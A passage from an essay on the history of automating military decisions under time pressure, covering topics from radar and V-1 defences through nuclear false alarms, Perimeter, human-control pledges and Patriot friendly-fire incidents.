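- Small groups of infantry with grenades and light machine guns moved from cover to cover and went around strongpoints instead of charging them.

By 1918 both sides could break through trench lines again, although machine guns were more numerous than ever. The race had shifted from rate of fire to armour, artillery and tactics, but only after nearly four years and millions of deaths.

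An army without machine guns in 1914 would have been at a terrible disadvantage, so each side had good reason to copy the other. Copying the weapon did not require either side to automate the decision to fire. Rivals can therefore be under great pressure to match a faster machine and still let people decide when to use it.

### Whether law slowed the machine gun

The U.S. Naval Institute notes that in the late nineteenth century many soldiers thought it wrong to use machine guns against "civilized troops". This norm protected the armies that already had the guns and allowed their use against everyone else, but it collapsed as soon as those armies fought each other.

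Treaties also did little to limit machine guns. In 1899 Russia, which was struggling to pay for new weapons, called a peace conference at The Hague and proposed that states stop introducing new kinds of firearms. The other governments refused. The conference banned expanding bullets and shells designed to spread poisonous gas, but it placed no limit on machine guns.

Stronger states used treaties to limit weaker ones' machine guns. The Brussels Act of 1890, an agreement against the slave trade, restricted imports of modern firearms into most of tropical Africa, which made it harder for Africans to catch up with European armies. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles limited defeated Germany to 792 heavy machine guns and 1,134 light ones, but set no such limit on the victors. Neither agreement restrained two armed rivals at the same time, as halting a race between them would have required.

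### How radar gave people more time in 1940

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and detects the echoes from distant objects. By 1940 Britain had a line of large radar stations, called Chain Home, along its coast. Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, describes how the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, which he led, turned their reports into orders:

1. A station detected approaching aircraft, on average about 80 miles away, and telephoned their position to Fighter Command's headquarters.
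2. Staff in the filter room there compared reports from different stations, removed errors and tried to tell enemy aircraft from British ones.
3. They telephoned the resulting tracks to several operations rooms at once, where plotters moved counters across a large map. The counters' colours showed in which five-minute period each report had arrived, and plotters removed them after 15 minutes.
4. The commander of a group, which covered a large region, decided which of its sectors should meet the raid and with how many fighters.
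5. The sector commander chose the squadrons and guided them by radio. Selected fighters transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute, which allowed ground stations to work out where they were.

Radar looked only out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear.

A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers 80 miles in about 19 minutes. A squadron at "readiness" could take off within 5 minutes, which left about 14 for reporting the raid, deciding what to do and climbing to meet it. A squadron that was only "available", at 20 minutes' notice, would have taken off too late. According to AVBrief's *Remembering ‘The Few’*, the map was updated only every three to five minutes, during which such a bomber would fly 12 to 21 miles.

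People made every decision in this chain. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System* calls command and control "human functions" that depend on technology. Radar helped mainly by giving earlier warning. Without it, fighters would have had to patrol constantly or take off after the bombers had arrived. The extra warning gave people time to decide, which reduced the pressure to remove them from the decision.

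The extra time also let people correct radar errors. Dowding writes that radar estimates of aircraft numbers were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred percent. A system that automatically launched fighters in proportion to those estimates could have wasted much of his force on a few aircraft.

Germany also had radar in 1940 but no comparable network for directing fighters. Britain's advantage in daylight lasted the whole battle, from July to October. As its daytime losses mounted, Germany got around this advantage by bombing more at night rather than by reacting faster. British pilots then had to find their targets in the dark, and Dowding admits that his system could not guide them accurately enough unless searchlights lit up the enemy. Germany later built its own network of radars and night fighters, so both sides had such defences by the time British bombers attacked German cities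 in large numbers.

### Strips of foil

Both sides also found that they could blind radar with cheap strips of metal foil, now called chaff. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, so a cloud of strips can hide an aircraft among false echoes. Germany's Würzburg radar had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so British strips were about 27 centimetres long.

Britain and Germany both tested the idea in 1942, but each held back for fear that the other would copy it. They had no agreement, since neither government knew that the other had the same secret, yet the restraint lasted more than a year. By the summer of 1943 Germany had few bombers left to attack Britain, and British commanders decided that they had more to gain than to lose by using it.

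On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers dropped millions of strips on their way to Hamburg. Twelve of the 791 aircraft did not return, a loss of 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city. German ground controllers could no longer guide each fighter to a particular bomber, and radar-aimed guns fired almost at random.

Germany recovered by giving its pilots more freedom. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers seemed to be heading, and pilots looked for them by eye, often against the glow of burning cities. By early 1944 many German night fighters also carried a new radar, the SN-2, whose wavelength of more than three metres made the short strips almost useless. On the night of 30 March 1944 Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, partly because of bright moonlight.

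The foil's greatest effect had faded within about eight months. Germany dropped its own version over Britain less than three months after Hamburg. In July 1944 a German crew landed by mistake at a British airfield in a fighter with an SN-2 radar, and Britain began to cut longer strips of foil. Neither side responded to the foil by giving machines more authority. Germany at first relied less on them, because pilots could improvise when radar became unreliable.

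### Automatic guns against the flying bomb

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London from northern France. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft that flew a preset course at 2,000 to 3,000 feet and reached about 340 miles an hour at the English coast. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the defences, wrote in The London Gazette (1948) that radar gave at best six minutes' warning before the bombs reached the coast. Fighters over land then had about five minutes to catch a bomb before it entered the belt of anti-aircraft guns south of London.

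The gunners had even less time. Hill found that the V-1 crossed the sky too quickly for crews to take readings and turn heavy guns by hand, even though its inability to dodge should have made it an easy target. They also had to aim far ahead of the bomb, which at 350 miles an hour would move about 1.6 kilometres if a shell took ten seconds to reach it. An ordinary shell also had to explode at a time set before firing. If the shell was travelling at 500 metres a second, an error of a tenth of a second would put the explosion 50 metres short of the intended point or beyond it.

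Three American devices took over most of this work:

- **The SCR-584 radar.** Operators found a target and locked the set onto it. An automatic electric control then kept the set pointing at the target, a method that first saw action in the flying-bomb battle, according to a despatch by General Frederick Pile, the head of Anti-Aircraft Command, in The London Gazette.
- **The M-9 gun director.** This electrical computer, which Britain called the No. 10 Predictor, used the radar's readings to calculate continuously where the target would be when a shell arrived. Motors could then turn the guns to that point.
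- **The proximity fuze.** A tiny radio in the nose of the shell sent out a signal and set off the explosive when the echo showed that a target was near.

People still selected the target, loaded the guns and decided whether to fire. After that, machines determined where to aim and when the shell would explode. This was more automated than the Maxim, which a gunner had to aim.

The new equipment arrived during a dispute between pilots and gunners. Outside the gun belt, gunners usually had to make sure that no British fighter was near before they fired, and a fighter could cover six miles in a minute. Both sides broke the rules by accident, and Hill saw distrust growing between them. On 13 July he decided to move all the guns to the coast, into a zone that fighters could not enter. The move took 23,000 people and about 60,000 tons of stores and ammunition. The heavy guns were in action again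 by dawn on 17 July.

Inside the zone, gunners no longer had to tell friend from enemy under pressure, because Hill had in effect made that decision in advance by drawing a line on a map. On the coast, the radars also had a clearer view, and the gunners could use proximity fuzes, which had been too dangerous inland because shells that missed might explode near houses.

The percentages below follow from figures in *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defence.

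| Period | Bombs observed | Fighters' share | Guns' share | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 32% | 9% | 43% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 22% | 32% | 28% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 11% | 52% | 10% |
| March 1945 | 125 | 3% | 70% | 10% |

On 28 August guns destroyed 65 of the 97 bombs that approached, fighters 23 and balloons 2, and only four reached London.

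These figures do not isolate the effect of automation, because the guns' position, their equipment and the crews' skill all changed within weeks. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of Collier's history, concludes that the move to the coast contributed more than any other single change. The new radars and predictors were less useful without it, and the best fuzes would hardly have been usable.

Britain automated the aiming of its guns to save lives, not because it would otherwise have lost the war. The bombs killed about 3,000 people in the first month, but Hill noted that the attacks hit nothing vital to the war effort, and pilots had destroyed almost a third of the bombs without automated aiming.

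Delegation also carried unusually little risk. In the delegation game, c was low because no person was aboard the target and most misses fell into the sea. The extra danger from two automated systems interacting, k, was close to zero because the V-1 could not react to anything the guns did.

The Germans did not always put speed first either. Fritz Gosslau, an engineer who helped design the V-1, later said that Germany could easily have fixed a fault that made the bomb slower than planned. According to *The Flying Bomb*, he explained that the high command left the fault alone because it thought a slower bomb drew more British guns and fighters away from the battle in Normandy. Other German officers would have welcomed the extra speed.

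The V-1's advantage over the defences lasted about two months. By mid-August, Hill was sure of stopping at least half the bombs in any weather. Allied troops captured the launching sites in early September, and Germany then launched V-1s from aircraft, which could approach from other directions. On 24 December about 50 aircraft launched bombs towards Manchester, where the defences were thin. Thirty crossed the coast, and the guns and fighters hit none of them. The guns' fast reactions could not protect Manchester because it was out of their range.

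Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London on 8 September, only weeks after the guns had become effective against the flying bomb. The rockets fell faster than sound, and Britain had no weapon that could shoot them down.

### SAGE and the ballistic missile

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States feared an attack by bombers flying over the Arctic. Dowding had accepted that some bombers would get through, but a single one might now destroy a city. Jet bombers also left less time to respond, and radars across a continent would produce more reports than people with telephones and counters could sort.

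Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore designed SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in which computers did the work of the filter room. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to direction centres. A computer in each centre combined the readings into tracks, showed the tracks on screens and calculated how fighters could intercept the bombers. Operators selected a track by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at it, then assigned a weapon. The computer could send steering instructions directly to a fighter's autopilot.

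The name "semi-automatic" was accurate, because people still decided what to attack. They had little choice but to give up the sorting and most of the arithmetic if they wanted a single picture of a large raid, but this did not force them to give up the decision to shoot. However, they had to base that decision on a picture they had no time to check.

SAGE had almost no time to give the United States an advantage. Its first direction centre began work in July 1958, eleven months after the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. Bombers took hours to reach the United States, but missiles took about half an hour and fighters could not intercept them. The Air Force still completed more than 20 centres because the Soviet Union also had bombers. It ran some of them until 1983 but never had to use any against a real attack.

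Missiles made SAGE's speed much less useful, but a quick decision was still just as urgent. Because an attack would leave at most half an hour to respond, American planners began to consider launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles before the attacking warheads land.

### The races that never started

Machine guns and radar are well documented because armies adopted them and fought with them. Historians have much less to study when a fast weapon was never copied. If they look only at weapons that spread, they will find that rivals copied them, but they cannot learn from those cases alone how often a new weapon starts a race.

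A gun patented in 1718 by the English inventor James Puckle was faster than a musket but did not start a race. It was mounted on a stand and had a crank that brought each round into line with a single barrel. In a trial in 1722 it fired 63 shots in seven minutes, about three times as fast as a soldier with a musket. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it seems never to have been used in war. No rival rushed to match it, and a century and a half passed before Gatling's gun. Puckle's gun may have been too complicated to make with the tools of the time. If so, it shows that some races fail to start because no practical weapon exists, rather than because anyone chose restraint.

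Deliberate restraint is even harder to find, because governments that decide against using a secret weapon have little reason to announce it. The British and German decisions to hold back radar-jamming foil are famous mainly because Britain reversed its decision and used the foil over Hamburg. If the war had ended in the spring of 1943, both decisions might have stayed in the archives for decades. Nobody knows how many similar decisions are still in the archives, so the known cases probably make copying look more inevitable than it was, though it is unclear by how much.

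## Nuclear warning and the pressure to launch quickly

The ballistic missiles that made SAGE's fighters much less useful also left leaders only minutes to decide whether to fire back. The superpowers let machines detect attacks and pass on orders, but mostly had people decide whether to launch.

### How many minutes a leader has

The time available depends on where the attacking missile starts:

| Missile | Approximate flight time |
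|---|---|
| Intercontinental, between the Soviet Union and the United States | 30 minutes |
| Submarine-launched, fired from near the target country's coast | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Pershing II, fired from West Germany at the western Soviet Union | 10 minutes or less |

The first figure comes from US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The United States began to deploy its Pershing II missile, which had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, in West Germany in late 1983. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that covers a distance R with the least possible energy has a flight time of √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,800 kilometres, that is about ten minutes.

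To launch on warning, before the attacking warheads land, the United States would have to fit these steps into the 30 minutes:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines soon after launch.
2. Radars pick up the missiles several minutes later, which provides an independent check.
3. Officers judge whether the attack is real, reach the president and explain the options.
4. The president decides.
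5. Crews launch the missiles, which then need time to get clear of the incoming warheads.

A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought a president would have at most ten minutes to decide, according to The Japan Times (2017). The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a maximum of twelve minutes.

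Missiles from submarines could leave no time to respond. In the 1960s, American radar gave three to seven minutes' warning of a launch off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Even if the president had decided instantly, a land-based missile that needed seven minutes to get clear might not have escaped in time.

### How sure a leader has to be

Launch on warning appeals to planners because missiles in fixed silos are easy to find and destroy. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 called firing on warning "the best military answer" to a possible submarine attack on the silos. Officials in the Carter administration objected that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service (2021) add that a president who could not launch that quickly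 would have to wait for better information.

A simple formula with hypothetical values illustrates the choice between launching at once and waiting. Let D be the harm from starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm, and let L be the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, when the country loses missiles it could have fired. If the warning has a probability p of being real, launching at once makes sense only when pL exceeds (1 − p)D, which means p must be above D/(D + L).

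If D and L are both 100, the leader should launch when the warning is more than 50 percent likely to be real. The threshold rises to 80 percent if L falls to 25, and to 99 percent if L falls to 1. A country that loses little by waiting can therefore demand much better evidence before launching. L resembles s2 in the delegation game, which is the loss a side avoids by not being the slower one.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

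NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, constantly had to sort real threats from false ones. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between duty officers about possible threats to North America in the 18 months from January 1979, about two a week. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. None reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

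On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack put its results on NORAD's live displays. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following March, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from submarines in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the White House military assistant Odom (1980) told his superior that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

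At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

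- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD continuously sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

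Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. A person following such a rule uses little more judgement than a machine would. After the June alarms, the command told the officer to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. NORAD also removed missile numbers from the test message. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, describes another remedy, a separate site for testing software to keep simulated attacks out of the live system.

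Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, recalled that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before he planned to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

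Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had prevented any irreversible step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that commanders might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, which could start the kind of mutual alarm that Schelling had modelled. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

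The false alarms also show how reliable an automatic launch system would have to be. At the rate of 1979 and early 1980, the United States would hold about 107 threat assessment conferences in 40 years. If a machine had a 1 percent chance of mistaking each incident for an attack, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 66 percent.

### Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), relations with the West were tense, partly because of the planned Pershing II deployment. The satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

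Petrov later explained that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. His main reason for doubting the alarm was his understanding of how a government would behave, which did not depend on the quality of the satellite data.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the computer's alarm. This probably overstates the importance of one officer. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also appear to have ruled out launching any missile until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. A warning alone would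 at most have led to a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate. Still, nobody knows how the leadership would have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Waiting for explosions was also dangerous, because the first ones might kill everyone with authority to order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response. According to the National Security Archive, if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with political and military leaders had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

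Accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, the system would first try to reach the General Staff, then transfer launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. The journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet planners considered a version with no people but rejected it. The officers in the bunker were a weaker safeguard if their orders required them to launch whenever the conditions were met than if they could refuse.

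Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if an attack killed the leader. In the formula above, Perimeter lowered L and so raised the amount of evidence needed to launch. An automated response can therefore relieve the pressure on leaders to decide quickly, but it brings the risk that the system will treat an accident or a loss of communications as an attack.

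The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones. Announcing it might have helped less than expected, since the British surveys found only inconsistent evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more effective.

### What made it safer to wait

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, does the most to reduce the risk of waiting. Missile submarines provide it because an attacker cannot easily find them. According to NTI, launching a missile takes twelve minutes from a submarine and two minutes from land. The slower launch matters little because the submarine does not have to fire before an attack arrives. The Congressional Research Service notes that surviving submarines, and bombers that had left their bases, could have allowed an American president to delay the response.

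Yet the United States added launch under attack, its term for a similar option, to its war plans in the late 1970s, well over a decade after it first deployed missile submarines. Leaders could wait because the submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate, but planners were still unwilling to lose their land-based missiles and kept the option of launching them quickly.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty protected second strikes by limiting defences against them. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Suppose a country would have 500 warheads left after an attack, and each enemy interceptor could stop one. If the enemy had 100 interceptors, 400 warheads would still get through, but 500 interceptors would stop them all and give the country a strong reason to launch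 before the attack destroyed its other warheads.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave leaders more time by banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, including every deployed Pershing II. The treaty did not cover submarines, which could still fire from close range, so some short-warning threats remained.

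A hotline can help a leader find out whether a warning is real. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link for written messages the next year. But a government that had launched an attack would also deny it, so a hotline is most useful for explaining accidents or defusing a crisis before any warning appears.

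Most of the treaty protection has since disappeared:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Missile submarines and other survivable forces | Still in service |
| ABM Treaty | Ended after the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Ended after the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it |
| American–Russian hotline | No announced closure, though the Kremlin described it in November 2024 as not in use |

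New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. The main remaining restraint is each country's own ability to survive an attack and retaliate.

### Does a secure second strike discourage automation?

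Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. Such a state gains little from a faster response and still bears the risk of error. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders may accept that risk. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) made an earlier version of this argument about automation in general.

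Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate. North Korea partly fits this prediction. Its nuclear law of September 2022 calls for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this might mean orders given to officers in advance rather than a machine that launches missiles. Pakistan has publicly supported human control over nuclear decisions, which does not support the prediction, though its forces might operate differently in a war.

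China fits the theory less well. For decades it had a small and fairly vulnerable arsenal, yet it is thought to have stored most warheads apart from their missiles, and it did not adopt launch on warning. It accepted a slow response instead of automating a fast one. A state can evidently tolerate doubts about its second strike if it believes that even a small chance of retaliation will deter an attacker.

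Russia presents the opposite difficulty because it has a large second-strike force but has also developed Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo designed to carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz links Russia's interest in such systems to its perceived weakness in conventional forces. That is plausible, but the theory would be untestable if scholars took every risky system as evidence that its owner lacked confidence.

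The type of government may also explain some of these cases. Horowitz points out that autocrats may distrust their soldiers and prefer machines that cannot disobey. The Soviet Union, Russia and North Korea could all have had this motive as well as a fear of attack, so their behaviour cannot show which mattered more.

Better detection of hidden forces could weaken confidence even in large arsenals. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, undersea sensors might track submarines, and AI might combine their data quickly enough to guide an attack. But an attacker also has to hit the target, which may move before the weapon arrives. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If the weapon took five minutes to arrive, the area would shrink to about 35 square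 kilometres.

The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each outcome were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 0.6 percent. Against ten launchers, the chance would be 60 percent. A state with few weapons therefore has more reason to fear better sensors, although one breakthrough could expose many launchers at once and make a large force more vulnerable too.

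Horowitz doubts that attackers will overcome these problems soon, especially underwater, where sensors have limited power and communicate poorly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent search. It adds that unjustified fears could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. What matters for Horowitz's theory is whether a government believes its forces are safe.

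AI could also give leaders more time to check the evidence by recognising a launch sooner, much as radar gave Britain more time in 1940. But engineers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulations. Operators who trusted it too much might not question its warnings the way Petrov questioned the satellite warning. Horowitz stresses that there is too little evidence to measure any of these effects.

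### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, covering actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

Other governments have since made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026, including the part about informing the president. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Counting China, Britain, France and Pakistan, seven of the nine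 nuclear-armed states have now endorsed some form of human control. The association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

These promises show that governments with very different arsenals see value in leaving the final decision to humans, but they do not set common rules. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that national positions and terms such as "human in the loop" remained unclear. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

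The difference between a machine making decisions and informing them matters most when time is short. In June 1980, people controlled every decision, but a machine gave them false information. They recovered because they could check it against independent sensors. A state could honour the Biden–Xi statement and still combine all its sensor data in one AI system, leaving a president ten minutes to accept or reject the system's conclusions.

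## Weapons and cyber defences that act faster than people today

A president who receives a nuclear warning has minutes to decide. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an anti-ship missile, and a tank crew may have less than one second to stop an anti-tank missile. Armed forces have let machines fire at such missiles by themselves for decades. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries.

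### Defences that fire by themselves

Aegis coordinates the radars and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, writes that Aegis compresses the steps from detecting a threat to engaging it "into seconds", while operators still select the weapon. Aegis also has a fully automatic mode, which according to SIPRI is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

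Phalanx, the gun that protected the USS Gravely, is a last line of defence and probably runs automatically as standard, with a person able to interrupt it. Its software checks three things before firing:

- The object is getting closer.
- It will hit the defended ship if it keeps to its predicted path.
- Its speed is within a set range, which operators can adjust.

Crews can also mark out where civilian and friendly aircraft are flying, so that the weapon fires only where it is safe. Air Marshal Hill's gun zone on the English coast in 1944 worked on the same principle. These limits matter because guns like Phalanx rarely have equipment for telling friend from enemy. Ammunition also limits how long the gun can fire. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds, which last about 21 seconds at its full rate of fire.

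Active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles, leave people the least time to react. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button after seeing a light. All 17 models that SIPRI examined therefore do everything from detection to firing without a person, though a crew can switch them off.

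Even here, a force can choose to go without the defence. The United States pioneered active protection but had not adopted any such system by 2017, partly because the explosive rounds could injure civilians and its own soldiers. It began hurrying to adopt one as anti-tank missiles spread and Russia became more threatening. In the delegation game's terms, the expected cost of machine error, c, outweighed the benefit until the threat grew.

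These defences face a simpler problem than rival forces that automate against each other. The incoming missile determines how much time they have to react, and a rival does not shorten that time by automating its own defensive guns. The extra danger from two automated systems interacting, k, is also small, as it was for the guns that shot down flying bombs in 1944.

Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee a good decision. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. SIPRI notes that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, believed a combat aircraft was descending towards them.

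### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an army psychologist. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

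That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks success then made the Army complacent. He warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble, but it reduced the training and experience of its crews.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both men on board. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes:

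1. The Tornado's identification transmitter had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew did not know.
2. As the jet descended, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
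4. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew made the decision themselves, and their training gave them little reason to use the time they had.

Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile instead homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

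The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot had to pick out nine threatening missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two of the 11 targets it engaged were friendly aircraft. That is only about one in every 20,000 friendly flights, but it is 18 percent of engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

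The Defense Science Board also blamed identification equipment that had already failed in exercises, and poor links between different air defences. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Army briefers blamed training as well, because Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at tracking aircraft.

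### Handing authority back to people

After the second shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

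The Army also added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened.

This is a clear case of a military taking authority back from a machine, but the circumstances made it unusually easy. The Americans had no need to persuade Iraq to do the same, and the missile threat had faded. A larger attack might have forced them to return authority to the software. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs ten seconds to judge each one, the crew can deal with only six. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he thinks that large missile attacks clearly require a high level of automation.

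More human control would not end such accidents either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s and hit one. Its crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Task & Purpose reported that Navy investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold fire.

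Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the Iran war. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an F-16, whose pilot survived, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). These cases do not show whether people or machines make more mistakes per decision, because nobody has counted how often each correctly held fire.

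### Drones that lose their radio link

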